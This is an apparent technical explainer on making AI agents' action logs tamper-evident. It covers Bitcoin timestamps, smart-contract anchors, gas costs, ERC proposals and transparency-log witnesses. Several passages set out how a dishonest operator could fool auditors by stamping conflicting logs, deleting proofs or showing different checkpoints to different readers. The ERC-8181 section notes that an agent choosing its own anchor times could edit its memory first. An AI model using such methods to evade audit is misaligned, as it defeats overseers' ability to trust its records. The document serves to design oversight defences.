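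The aggregation and calendar servers can go offline, but they can't forge a proof, because its path has to end in a header that Bitcoin's miners produced. This is the main advantage over RFC 3161, where a proof depends entirely on the authority's honesty and its key.

### A timestamp for one commit

In the earlier example, r3 was the commit that recorded the agent's report to the user. Suppose the recorder stamps it at once:

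```
git cat-file commit HEAD > r3.txt
ots stamp r3.txt
```

The first command writes out the commit exactly as Git stores it, so an auditor can produce the same bytes from any clone. If the commit message contains the SHA-256 epoch root, the proof doesn't depend only on the SHA-1 names that Git gives to files.

The earlier toy function T(x, y) can stand in for the real hashes. It computes 7x + 3y and keeps the last two digits.

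| Time | What happens | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:05:20 | The client hashes r3.txt | | 52 |
| 16:05:20 | It adds the nonce, 17 | T(52, 17) = 415 | 15 |
| 16:05:21 | The aggregation server pairs this with another user's hash, 40 | T(15, 40) = 225 | 25 |
| 16:40 | The calendar pairs it with an earlier entry, 68 | T(68, 25) = 551 | 51 |
| 16:40 | The calendar puts 51 in a transaction whose other data is 9 | T(9, 51) = 216 | 16 |
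| 17:02 | A miner pairs the transaction with another, 72, and writes the root into the header | T(16, 72) = 328 | 28 |

The complete proof holds 17, 40, 68, 9 and 72, the side on which each one goes, and the block number. An auditor who has r3.txt starts from its hash, 52, and reaches 28, which matches the header. If the operator offers the forged commit r9 with the same proof, and its hash is 58, the path gives 57, 19, 33, 62 and 50, which doesn't match the header. The operator can stamp r9 separately, but that proof will lead to a block that a miner found after 18:00.

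*Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps* (2016) shows the same pattern in a real commit, the one that released version 0.2.0 of Todd's software. The author date is 00:10:20 on 15 September 2016, the signature's date is five seconds later, and Bitcoin's date is 01:07:08. The first two come from the signer's computer. Bitcoin's date makes them plausible, as Todd puts it, because the commit can't have been made much later than they indicate.

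Todd also built timestamps into signed Git commits so that older signatures can still be trusted after the signing key is stolen or expires. A thief can sign a new commit and backdate it, so without further evidence every signature from that key becomes doubtful, including the genuine ones. A timestamp from before the theft shows that a signature was made before the key was stolen. This would help an operator whose recorder signs its entries, provided someone can establish when the theft took place.

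### Why the user pays nothing

Stamping 10,000 files one by one would take 10,000 Bitcoin transactions, each with a fee. With a Merkle tree, one transaction is enough, and it stays the same size even if the tree covers ten million files. The calendar's operator pays the fee. If a transaction costs $2 and covers 100,000 hashes (both numbers are invented), each hash costs 0.002 cents, which is too little to be worth billing. Todd estimated that a full copy of a calendar would grow by about three gigabytes a year, so storage is cheap too.

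He later used the system to stamp all 750 million files in the Internet Archive, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*. In a single Merkle tree over that many files, each file's path needs only thirty hashes, or 960 bytes. Dozens of companies also use OpenTimestamps, according to slides from SFSCON (2025), an Italian conference on free software.

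Since nobody pays, nobody has a contract either. If a calendar breaks its promise, the user can only hope that another one kept it.

### Hours, not seconds

A miner sets the time in a block's header, and Bitcoin's rules only limit how wrong it can be. Other nodes reject a block dated more than two hours ahead of their own clocks, or at or before the median time of the previous eleven blocks. That median is normally about an hour old. Todd considers a block time very likely to be accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day.

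For an auditor the dangerous error is a block time that is too early, because it makes data look older than it is. Todd proposed a cautious reading:

T = (latest time in N successive blocks) + 2 hours

The N blocks begin with the one that contains the timestamp. If dishonest miners control a share q of the computing power, the chance that they find all N blocks is q^N. With q = 0.5 and N = 7, this is 0.8%, so the probability that at least one block time is honest is about 99%. With q = 0.2 and N = 6, that probability is 99.99%.

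In the discussion that followed, Tom Harding objected that determined miners could keep building a separate chain after one attempt at N blocks in a row, and with half the computing power they would eventually have a chain of any length. Todd agreed that his formula assumes miners don't want to lose money on blocks that never enter the main chain. He added that an auditor with an up-to-date Bitcoin node would reject those blocks anyway. For an auditor relying on a Bitcoin timestamp, the node's connection to the real network therefore matters more than the exact value of N.

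This imprecision matters in the dispute. Commit r3 is in a block dated 17:02. Seven blocks take until about 18:00, and adding two hours gives 20:00. Read cautiously, the proof shows only that r3 existed by 20:00, so somebody could have written it at 18:00 but not the next morning. An RFC 3161 token dated 16:05:21 would settle the question for anyone who trusts the authority. A recorder can easily get both proofs for the same root, so that the token gives the precise time and the Bitcoin proof limits how far a dishonest authority could have backdated the token.

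As with other separate anchors, the order of Bitcoin timestamps doesn't reliably show which hash was submitted first. If one user's calendar is slow, a hash that another user submits later can enter the blockchain before theirs.

### No later than, and no earlier than

Both kinds of timestamp prove only that certain bytes existed no later than a certain time, a limit Brömme describes for anchors in general. Haber and Stornetta accordingly describe a timestamp as evidence that nobody has backdated a document.

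A person who plans ahead can also stamp several versions of a record. In Todd's example, a colleague wrote X in a chat and now claims to have written Y. A year-old timestamp on the chat log helps only if nobody could have known back then that the difference would matter. Otherwise either person could have stamped two conflicting logs and later produced the convenient one. An operator who expects trouble could likewise stamp one log with an approval and another without it, within the same minute. OpenTimestamps keeps no public list of what each user has submitted, so the customer wouldn't find out about the second log.

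Sometimes an auditor also needs to know that a record is no older than it appears. For instance, an operator might present last month's successful safety test as today's. Bayer and colleagues point out that a document can show it is no older than claimed only by including something nobody could have predicted. The hash of the latest Bitcoin block is suitable because no one knows it until a miner finds the block.

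Suppose the recorder copies the hash of a block dated 15:58 into the first event of an epoch, and later gets the epoch root into the block dated 17:02. The finished records must then have been created after the first block and before the second. Allowing for errors in the block times, the auditor can place them between about 14:00 and 20:00. A randomness beacon, which publishes a new random number at fixed intervals, would make the lower limit more precise, but the auditor would have to trust its operator.

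This lower limit applies only to the finished bytes, so an operator could write most of a false log in the morning, paste in the 15:58 hash in the afternoon and then compute the hash chain. The unpredictable value has to be part of the activity itself to date that activity. Haber and Stornetta give the example of a telephone exchange that can't put through a call without information from the previous call. For an agent, another company's server could reject any command that didn't include the latest block hash, and keep its own record of the commands it received.

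### How people lose good proofs

A pending proof is the easiest to lose. It contains the calendar's address but no signature from the calendar, so if the calendar shuts down before anyone runs "ots upgrade", the user has no evidence that it ever received the hash. Todd calls the calendars a central point of failure. At launch, the client therefore sent every hash to two calendars and saved the proof only if both answered, so that either could complete it later. A recorder should also run the upgrade every day and raise an alarm if a proof is still pending after, say, two days. The "--wait" option avoids the problem by waiting for the Bitcoin confirmation, which is acceptable for a background job.

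Checking a complete proof no longer requires the calendar, but somebody has to keep the ".ots" file. The blockchain holds a single root for many users and contains neither the operator's name nor the nonce, so nobody can connect r3 to block 17:02 without that file. A dishonest operator could therefore delete the proof for r3, keep the later one for r9 and present r9 as the only log that ever existed. The anchor for r3 would still be in Bitcoin, but it would be useless. To prevent this, the customer or an auditor needs a copy of both the proof and the stamped file. The recorder can provide these by committing each proof to the Git repository, from which an outside mirror fetches it along with the log.

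The stamped file can also change by accident, which causes the same kind of false alarm as reformatted JSON. Git for Windows can convert line endings when it writes files to disk, and some text editors add a line break at the end of the file. It is safest to archive the exact bytes next to the proof and never open them in an editor.

An auditor who checks the proof through a website instead of a local Bitcoin node trusts that site to report the right block header. This may be enough for a quick look, but not for a dispute over money.

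### Why old proofs weaken

A timestamp can stop being reliable proof even if nobody has altered it or the log. If somebody breaks the hash function behind it, every earlier timestamp that used that function becomes doubtful. Haber and Stornetta contrast this with electronic payments, which remain valid even if somebody later breaks the method that authenticated them.

| What goes wrong | Signed token (RFC 3161) | Complete OpenTimestamps proof |
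|---|---|---|
| The service closes | The token still works if someone kept the authority's certificates | The proof still works |
| A thief gets the service's key | All its tokens are doubtful without other evidence of their age | No effect, because the proof contains no signature by the service |
| Someone breaks the signature method | Anyone can forge a token with an old date | The path contains only hashes, but Bitcoin itself could be disrupted |
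| Someone finds hash collisions | A cheat can prepare two files that fit one token | A cheat can prepare two files that fit one proof |

If Bitcoin ever stopped working, an auditor would still need a trustworthy copy of its old headers. These take up about four megabytes a year (80 bytes every ten minutes), so many archives could keep them.

An ageing timestamp can be renewed by stamping the old evidence again with a stronger method before the old one fails. If nobody could yet forge the old token when the new timestamp was made, the new timestamp shows that the token is genuine, and its original date still counts. Haber and Stornetta proposed this in 1991, but they suggested stamping only the old certificate. They corrected this a year later with Bayer, because if the weakness is in the hash function, a cheat could find another document that fits the old certificate. The new timestamp has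 to cover the document and the certificate together.

RFC 4998, an IETF standard from 2007, defines two procedures for this. If only the signature is at risk, the archive hashes the old token and has an authority stamp it with a stronger signature. The archive doesn't need to reread the data. If the hash function is at risk, the archive has to hash all the original data with a new function, together with the earlier tokens, and have the result stamped, so an operator who has kept only hashes can't do this.

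If the signature on a 2026 token becomes forgeable in 2031, the archive must renew the token before then to preserve proof of the 2026 date. After a renewal in 2030, an auditor in 2045 can check the newest token first, confirm that each older one was still sound when the next one covered it, and so verify the 2026 date. If the archive waited until 2032, the new token would prove only that the log existed in 2032. A dishonest operator might prefer to let the earlier proof lapse, so the outsider who holds the copies should also renew the tokens.

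### The cryptographic findings of 2026

Many authorities sign with RSA, which is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large public number into its two prime factors. Anyone who finds the factors can compute the private key and sign whatever they like. The question of timing became more pressing on 19 September 2026, when Stephen Weis published the factors of an 896-bit challenge number in *RSA-896* (2026). He had found them with Anthropic's AI model Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing software to run on graphics processors, and that the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

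Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the factoring of RSA-896 was the second record in 16 days, but he considers RSA-2048 still out of reach for ordinary computers. This result therefore doesn't endanger tokens signed with a 2048-bit key. Tokens from the early years of RFC 3161 may be less safe, because 1024-bit keys were common then. If nobody renewed such a token, an auditor should no longer rely on the signature alone.

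In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on two other methods. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other is a new attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither affected any system in use, but the HAWK result shows that renewing a proof with a newer scheme isn't automatically safer.

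More serious news followed on 2 December, when US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). NIST, which sets US civilian standards for cryptography, published a statement the next day (NIST, 2026), but it named no algorithms, according to Soghoian (2026) in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

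On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

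Nobody outside the small group that knows the details can therefore tell whether any timestamp authority uses an affected method, and the available information does not show that RFC 3161 or OpenTimestamps is broken. SLH-DSA, one of the unaffected standards, builds its signatures entirely from hash functions, and some versions of it use SHA-256. This is weak, indirect evidence that SHA-256 is still sound. But timestamps also need it to be infeasible to find two files with the same hash, and SLH-DSA depends much less on that property.

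An operator can renew its timestamps before the details of the weakness are known. It can put all its logs and old tokens in one Merkle tree and obtain two new timestamps for the root, one through OpenTimestamps and one from an authority that signs with a post-quantum standard, if it can find such an authority. This takes little more time than reading and hashing the archive. If the weakness turns out to affect the old tokens, the new timestamps will preserve their original dates, provided that nobody could forge tokens before the renewal.

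## What does a smart-contract ledger add, and what does it cost?

A smart contract can keep a public list of what each user submitted, which OpenTimestamps does not do. The contract is a small program on a blockchain, usually Ethereum or a compatible network, whose nodes run it and check the result. The operator can't edit the values in the contract's storage unless the code allows it. Some contracts let their owner replace the code later, and an operator who owns one could still change the anchor, so an auditor should check for this first.

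### What the contract stores

Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote a contract of about 30 lines for the Flight Recorder. When an epoch closes, the recorder sends the contract the epoch root and a back-pointer, the hash of the previous epoch root. The contract saves both under the epoch number, along with the sender's address and the block's time. The address comes from the key that signed the transaction, and the block's producer sets the time, so the recorder can't make up either. No part of the log itself goes on the chain.

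A simplified contract in Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, could look like this:

```
struct Anchor { bytes32 root; bytes32 previous; uint256 time; }
mapping(address => mapping(uint256 => Anchor)) public anchors;

function anchor(uint256 epoch, bytes32 root, bytes32 previous) external {
    require(anchors[msg.sender][epoch].time == 0, "already anchored");
    anchors[msg.sender][epoch] = Anchor(root, previous, block.timestamp);
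}
```

This version stores each root by sender and epoch number, so several recorders can share the contract. It rejects a second root for an epoch that already has one.

To check the deletion in the earlier toy log, an auditor computes the epoch root, 61, from the entry's hash, 45, and its inclusion proof. The auditor then reads the root for epoch 0 from the contract and confirms that it is also 61. Finally, the auditor checks that each back-pointer in the series matches the root before it.

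The operator hands over a decryption key to let the auditor read the entry as well. The Flight Recorder derives a key for each epoch from one master secret, and a key for each event from the epoch's key, so the operator can reveal three events out of a thousand by disclosing three keys. But anyone who obtains an epoch's key, for instance through a court order, can read every event in that epoch.

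### How a public series exposes a fork

Suppose the recorder anchors root 61 for epoch 0 at 16:07 and root 63 for epoch 1 at 16:30. At 18:00 the operator rewrites the deletion entry, which changes the two roots to 08 and 04. With OpenTimestamps, the operator could stamp the new log and throw away the old proof. On a smart-contract ledger, the old roots remain publicly visible under the operator's address.

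If the operator submitted 08 as the root of epoch 0 anyway, the simplified contract would reject it. For a contract that accepts it, Bindschaedler and colleagues propose counting the earlier transaction and treating the later one as evidence of misbehaviour. With such a contract, the auditor should read the transaction history as well as the current values, in case the second root has overwritten the first. The operator could also submit 08 as the root of epoch 2, but a genuine epoch 2 would have to build on 63, and 08 doesn't. Its remaining option is to start a new series from another address, which works only if the auditor doesn't know the old address.

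A contract could also hold a deposit and pay it to whoever presents two conflicting roots from the same sender, since such a conflict is easy to prove. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest deposits of this kind as future work, because people need a reason to check a public series, even though anyone can.

If the recorder anchors every 100 events, outsiders can tell how busy the agent is from how often anchors appear in the public series. Anchoring at fixed time intervals hides this.

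### Gas, gwei and dollars

Ethereum measures computing work in gas. The sender pays for each unit of gas at a price quoted in gwei (billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency). Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 anchors to a test network for Base, a layer 2 (a cheaper blockchain that posts its data to a main chain). Each anchor used 91,800 gas on average.

The first anchor used 71,680 gas, and the later ones used 91,976. This is probably because the first epoch has no predecessor, so its back-pointer is zero, and leaving that storage slot empty saves about 20,000 gas. That explanation is simpler and fits better than the paper's, which attributes the difference to "cold" and "warm" storage. A long-running recorder therefore pays the higher amount for every anchor after the first.

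Ether has no value on a test network, so the researchers measured the gas but projected the dollar costs. They assumed an ether price of $2,500 and a gas price of 30 gwei on Ethereum itself:

91,800 × 30 gwei = 0.002754 ether = $6.885 per anchor

For a layer 2 they assumed 0.01 gwei, which gives $0.0023. The compromise window is the epoch size multiplied by the average time between events. At one event a second, 100,000 events take about 28 hours, and the projections come out as follows:

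| Events per epoch | Compromise window | Anchors | Projected cost on Ethereum | Projected cost on a layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10,000 | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 1,000 | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | 100 | $688.50 | $0.23 |

Halving the window doubles the cost. But agents work in bursts, so some entries can wait much longer than the average. If the deletion is event 37 of an epoch and the agent is then idle overnight, the entry stays unanchored until 63 more events arrive the next morning. The recorder should therefore also close an epoch after a fixed time, say one minute, even if it isn't full.

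### The same sum at late-2026 fees

The layer-2 projection is the gas multiplied by the gas price, so it omits the separate fee that Base charges for publishing each transaction's data on Ethereum. Base says this data fee is typically the larger of the two. *Transaction fees 101*, from Optimism, whose software Base originally used, describes it as typically the smaller for transactions that carry little data, and an anchor carries very little.

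Fees have also changed since the researchers chose their assumptions. Base's *Configuration Changelog* shows that the network introduced a minimum gas price of 0.0002 gwei in December 2025 and raised it in steps to 0.005 gwei by February 2026. The February minimum was 25 times the original but half the gas price the researchers assumed. On Ethereum itself, the median gas price was 0.062 gwei on 26 November 2026, according to CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained*. Ether traded near $1,400 in early December, as EconoTimes reported in *Ether's $1,400 Snapshot Shows a Wide Gap From Its All-Time High* (2026).

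With these numbers, an anchor costs about $0.008 on Ethereum and $0.0006 on Base, before Base's data fee:

| Events per epoch | Ethereum, 100,000 events | Base without the data fee, 100,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $79.68 | $6.43 |
| 100 | $7.97 | $0.64 |
| 1,000 | $0.80 | $0.06 |

For a deliberately high estimate of the data fee, suppose an anchor takes up 250 bytes and publishing uses 40 gas a byte, or 10,000 gas in all. At 0.062 gwei this comes to $0.0009 per anchor, so 1,000 anchors on Base would cost about $1.50 in total, still less than the projected $2.30. But the fee rises with Ethereum's own prices. At the 30 gwei and $2,500 per ether that the researchers assumed, the data fee for 1,000 anchors would be $750. The real fee would be far lower, because layer 2s compress their data and publish it in a cheaper form, but a fee of just $2.30 would double the projected cost. An operator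 can find the fee it actually paid in the "l1Fee" field of the transaction's receipt.

Anchoring on Ethereum's main chain costs little more than a thousandth of the projection. The researchers found it 3,000 times as expensive as anchoring on a layer 2, but at these fees the ratio is about 12. An operator can therefore afford to anchor on Ethereum directly and avoid the extra risks of a layer 2.

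The low fee may not last. Ethereum's weekly revenue had fallen 88% in four weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Mainnet Revenue Falls 88% Over Four Weeks to About $1.51 Million* (2026). If the fee per transaction fell by the same proportion, the $7.97 in the table would have been about $66 four weeks earlier. The price of ether is also unstable. It was above $3,000 earlier in the year, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ethereum drops 6.1% to $1,328, a new low for 2026* (2026) gives a lower price for 5 December than the one used here. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest a recorder that lengthens its epochs when fees rise. This limits spending but also lengthens the compromise window.

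### Is there really no need for prior agreement?

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five arrangements and conclude that only on-chain anchoring requires no prior agreement between the parties. They argue that using a timestamp authority or a third party's log requires both sides to have accepted that third party in advance. Their experiments did not test this claim, because they compared the Flight Recorder only with versions of it that had no anchor. They leave a comparison with signed digests or timestamp authorities to future work.

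The claim is true in a narrow sense. Two companies that have never dealt with each other can both read Ethereum, and neither has to accept a notary that the other picked. But both have to accept the chain, and a customer would have good reason to refuse one that the operator's business partners run. A Bitcoin timestamp, which the comparison leaves out, requires just as little agreement, and its verifier doesn't need to know any contract or sender.

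With a contract, the verifier needs to know which contract and address the operator uses. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that each operator publish them elsewhere, for example in a signed manifest. But an operator could prepare two manifests for two logs kept from the first day, one in which every risky command has an approval and another in which none does. It could anchor each log from a separate address, and both series of anchors would be correctly dated and free of gaps. After a dispute, the operator would publish the manifest for whichever log helped it. On Base, the second series would cost it 64 cents plus the data fee for every 100,000 events.

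The customer can prevent this by having the chain, the contract and the sender's address written into the service agreement before the agent starts work. This still requires a prior agreement, but an address is much easier to agree on than whom to trust.

*ERC-8281* (Zwicker, 2026), a related proposal, made a similar claim that had to be narrowed. It describes the Observation Commitment Protocol, which is meant to let anyone verify a record without relying on the system that produced it. (An ERC, or Ethereum Request for Comments, is a proposed standard for contracts and apps.) A contract receives a hash and publishes it with the committer's address in an event, a message that stays in the chain's history. A verifier hashes the data, compares the result with the hash in the event and confirms that the event is on the chain.

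During the public discussion, a participant, HaoXuan40404, pointed out that any contract can publish an identical-looking event naming any committer. Zwicker agreed that only the digest is self-verifying. A verifier can recompute the hash, but has to trust the contract about who sent it. Even an honest contract names only the immediate sender, so if a relay service submits the hash, the event names the relay service as the committer. The developers changed the draft accordingly. The proposal received its number in June 2026 and went to Ethereum's editors for review.

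The chain doesn't supply the log either. At 512 bytes per event, 100,000 events take up about 51 megabytes, while 1,000 epoch roots take up 32 kilobytes. A verifier needs the event records, the inclusion proofs and the keys to read the records. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that the parties must arrange access to these separately.

### How anchoring can stall or go wrong

Many layer 2s rely on a single sequencer, the server that decides which transactions go into the next block and in what order. If it fails or excludes the recorder's transactions, new anchors stop, though the old ones remain valid. The recorder can usually force a transaction through by submitting it on the main chain, but this can take hours and requires ether there. Transactions can also be delayed while the sequencer is working. Base, for example, sometimes limits how much data it publishes, and transactions may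 then wait regardless of the fee they offer. The sequencer's owner may also be a party to a dispute over the log. If Coinbase ran an agent and anchored its log on Base, whose sequencer it operates, a cautious customer would want a second anchor somewhere else.

For a short time after an anchor enters a block, the network may replace that block with another one. This is called a reorganisation, and it removes the anchor until someone includes it again. Ethereum normally takes about 15 minutes to make a block final. Base has produced a block every 200 milliseconds since November 2026, but users must trust the sequencer for the order of transactions until Base's data is in a final Ethereum block. The compromise window is therefore several minutes longer than the epoch, whatever the epoch size. A reorganisation could also give a dishonest operator a second chance to choose a root. A customer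 who had saved the first signed transaction would still have evidence, because its signature remains valid.

The recorder pays for each anchor in ether, and when its wallet is empty, the agent keeps working without anchors. At Base's minimum gas price, 0.001 ether (about $1.40) pays for roughly 2,180 anchors before data fees, enough for two and a half days at one anchor every 100 seconds. Heavy traffic can double the gas price in about 35 seconds, so a balance that looks sufficient in the evening may run out by morning. The recorder needs a low-balance alarm and a wallet that the agent can't spend from. The first anchor after a gap also covers the missed epochs, but it can't show that nobody rewrote them in the meantime.

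A thief who gets the recorder's signing key can't change old anchors, but can submit a false root for the next epoch before the recorder submits the honest one. Under the rule that the earlier transaction counts, the false root becomes official and the honest root looks like misbehaviour. If the contract rejects second roots, the thief can also block the honest roots for the next thousand epochs by submitting false ones in advance, for about a dollar. A dishonest operator could also disown a root it had submitted by claiming that a thief sent it. It helps to keep the key in separate hardware and to let a second key, held by someone else, appoint a replacement. Each replacement should leave a public record, so that an auditor can tell which key was valid for which epoch.

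### Ethereum's proposals for agents

Several proposals would give agents a common way to anchor their records. Anyone can deploy a contract that follows a draft, so a proposal may be in use long before its text is final.

Wu's *ERC-8263*, still a draft in 2026, is the closest proposal to the Flight Recorder. One shared contract on each chain accepts hashes from many agents. The first version used about 50,000 gas per anchor, a little over half of what the Flight Recorder needs. It also required the agent's signature on each hash, so that a relay service could pay the fee without becoming the author of the record. An agent with an empty wallet could then still anchor its hashes, as long as the relay service kept operating.

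*Composition Note*, by Wu, Zwicker and Merlini, describes the later interface, which is simpler. A caller submits an identifier for the agent and a hash, which can be a Merkle root for a whole batch, and the contract publishes both in an event with the caller's address. The interface has no epoch number and doesn't require a back-pointer, so the contract will accept 61, 63, 08 and 04 if an operator anchors them one after another. The auditor has to list every hash under the agent's identifier and ask the operator to account for each. Anyone can add hashes under that identifier, so the auditor also has to know which callers are authorized to submit hashes for the agent.

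Cyan and Ruderman's *ERC-8181* is more ambitious and less suited to an audit. It is meant to give AI agents control of their own identity. *The Agent That Owns Itself* (Antoine, 2026) describes its two types of anchor. A "state" anchor holds the hash of the agent's memory and a link to the data. An "action" anchor does the same for a piece of work and ties it to the state in which the agent produced it. The contract can restrict a key to anchoring alone, so that someone who steals it can't spend the agent's money. In December 2025 an AI agent with the same first name as the proposal's first author, Kieran Cyan, anchored its own state on Base's test network at a time it chose itself. GitHub listed the proposal as an open draft in March 2026.

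The contract accepts whatever hash the agent's key submits, so such anchors don't amount to the chain of custody Antoine considers them to be for an agent accused of producing malicious output. An agent that chooses when to anchor can edit its memory first, and without numbered epochs nobody can tell that a checkpoint is missing. The proposal recommends, but doesn't require, secure hardware to protect the agent's key and software.

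ERC-8004 is the most widely used of these proposals, and it is more a directory than a log. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three registries, for agents' identities, feedback from their clients and checks by independent validators. The contracts went live on Ethereum in January 2026, according to Antoine. A copy of the proposal from April is marked "draft", but the proposal may have advanced since, because *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), which depends on it, was final by June.

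An operator could use the identity registry to publish the address from which it anchors. The registry accepts extra entries for each agent and publishes an event whenever one changes. A customer could then look up which address was listed on the day of the deletion and see the date of any later change. This only works if both sides know the agent's number in the registry, because an operator can register the same agent twice.

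### When a registry link changes

Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* says the registry stores only a number, an owner, a link to a file and a few optional entries, such as a verified wallet, on the chain for each agent. The linked file contains the agent's description and services. The owner, or someone the owner has approved, can replace the link at any time with a single call to `setAgentURI`, according to Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*.

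Suppose the file for the agent in the dispute describes its database access as read-only. After the deletion, the owner uploads a new file to IPFS that describes full access and includes a warning to customers about the risk, then points the registry to the new file's CID. The agent keeps its number and its owner. Anyone who now queries the registry gets only the new link, and neither file refers to the other. An auditor can find the old link and the date of the change in the chain's event history, but the old file survives only if somebody has pinned it.

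Ethereum's *ERC-8004* says the audit trail is guaranteed to stay intact because nobody can delete links and hashes from the chain. That is true of the history, but most readers will see only the current entry. The same is true of the validation registry, where a validator can answer the same request several times. A score of 0 can therefore become 100, and the earlier score remains only in the event log.

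The feedback registry files scores under the agent's number, not the CID, so they survive a metadata update. Good scores that customers gave to a read-only agent can therefore appear next to a description of an agent that can delete their data. For an audit, this is a greater worry than the one raised in RNWY's *AI Agent Metadata on IPFS*, which wrongly warns that an update wipes out an agent's reputation overnight. RNWY offers a service for tracking such changes.

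If the link is a changeable address, such as an IPNS name, the chain doesn't record that the file has changed. A customer who relies on a description should save the file and its hash on the day of signing.

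## Can independent witnesses replace a blockchain?

An anchor on Ethereum is hard to rewrite because thousands of computers keep the same list. A few named organisations, called witnesses, can offer similar protection without a blockchain if each one remembers the last state of the log it saw and signs only states that extend it. The idea grew out of the public logs that guard against false website certificates.

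### Logs for website certificates

A browser trusts a website's certificate because a company called a certificate authority signed it. If an authority signs a certificate for a bank's address and gives it to a criminal, the bank may never find out. Laurie and colleagues designed Certificate Transparency to make such certificates easier to detect. Authorities put their certificates in public logs, and the bank checks the logs for any it didn't request.

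The log operator makes two signed commitments, so nobody has to take its word. When someone submits a certificate, the operator immediately signs a timestamp, promising to add the certificate to the log within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay. Browsers are meant to reject certificates without this timestamp, and anyone who holds the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof. The operator also regularly adds new entries to a Merkle tree and signs the root together with the tree's size and the time. Laurie and colleagues call this signed record a signed tree head, and newer specifications call it a checkpoint.

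A consistency proof shows that a later checkpoint extends an earlier one. The toy function T(x, y), which keeps the last two digits of 7x + 3y, is enough to illustrate one. The log in the imagined dispute starts with its three events, 12, 45 and 83. Using the tree shape of certificate logs, their root is 82. An auditor writes down "size 3, root 82".

By evening the log has four more events, 26, 51, 20 and 74, and the operator signs a checkpoint with size 7 and root 93. To show that the first three events are unchanged, the operator sends four hashes: 83, 26, 19 and 41. The 19 covers the first two events and the 41 covers the last three. The auditor rebuilds both roots from them:

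| Root | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old, size 3 | T(19, 83) = 382 | 82 |
| New, size 7 | T(83, 26) = 659 | 59 |
| | T(19, 59) = 310 | 10 |
| | T(10, 41) = 193 | 93 |

Suppose the operator had changed the deletion from 45 to 46. The first two events would hash to 22, and the new root would be 40. If the operator sends 22 in the proof, the old root comes out as 03 instead of 82. If it sends 19, the old root is right but the new one comes out as 93 instead of 40. With SHA-256, nobody can find hashes that satisfy both calculations. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

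### One log, two audiences

A consistency proof only connects checkpoints that the same person has seen. The operator could keep two logs, sign root 93 for the customer and root 40 for the insurer, both at size 7, and extend each log consistently for years. Every proof that either of them requested would be valid. If they compared checkpoints, the two signed roots would prove equivocation, because *tlog checkpoint* says a log must never sign two checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect. But the customer and the insurer may not know about each other, and an attacker who controls the customer's network can block the comparison.

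A witness makes the comparison before anyone relies on the checkpoint. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, from a community project for cryptographic specifications called C2SP, works as follows:

1. The log operator sends the witness a new checkpoint, the size of the last one the witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness checks the log's signature against a key it already has.
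3. It checks that the old size matches its own records and that the proof is valid.
4. It saves the new checkpoint, and only then returns its own signature with the time.

The witness receives only hashes and needs to store just one checkpoint per log. If it has signed size 7 with root 93, it will reject size 7 with root 40. Its software must check the size and save the new checkpoint in a single operation. Otherwise two requests that arrive together could both pass, and the smaller checkpoint could overwrite the larger one. The witness would then have no record covering the newest entries and could sign a different continuation.

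The protection depends on how many signatures a reader demands. Suppose there are n witnesses and every reader accepts a checkpoint with k signatures. Two conflicting checkpoints need 2k signatures, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness never does. With five witnesses:

| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a fork | Witnesses offline before new checkpoints stall |
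|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

If two signatures are enough, the operator can show one log to two honest witnesses and the other log to two more. The calculation also assumes that the customer and the insurer use the same list of five witnesses.

Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021), a note from a project that builds transparency logs, describes how an operator can mislead a reader without forking the log. In the dispute, the operator would append a false approval at 18:00 and show the insurer the new checkpoint with all its witness signatures, while still showing the customer the 16:00 checkpoint. Both checkpoints are genuine, so nobody can prove misconduct afterwards.

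Sigsum's remedy is a timestamp that the witnesses roughly check, which lets the customer reject an old checkpoint. C2SP's signatures can include a timestamp too. According to *tlog cosignature*, a timestamped signature also asserts that the witness knew of no larger consistent tree at that moment. The customer may still need more signatures than the insurer. If the insurer accepts signatures from any two of five witnesses, the operator could get fresh signatures on the old checkpoint from the other three, so the customer would have to require four. The protocol's developers have not yet settled how readers like the customer should get the extra signatures.

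### A registry for agents

*The Agent Record* (1F916 Protocol Project, 2026) applies this design to AI agents. The current version, an individual Internet-Draft published on 12 August, expires on 13 February 2027. The project keeps a separate log for each agent in its registry, 1f916.ai, and reports more than 600 agents.

Each log is a hash chain. Every five minutes the registry computes a Merkle root and signs a checkpoint containing the root and the log's name, size and time. A witness fetches the checkpoint, checks it against the last one it fetched, countersigns it and publishes the countersignature where the registry can't write. If the witness runs on its own five-minute timer, an entry could wait almost ten minutes for a countersignature.

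The registry should also give the agent a signed receipt for each event it accepts. If the event never appears under a checkpoint, the agent can publish the receipt as evidence. The registry also has to disclose who holds each key, for example the agent, its platform or a hardware module. This matters in a dispute because a signature made with a key the platform holds may not come from the agent.

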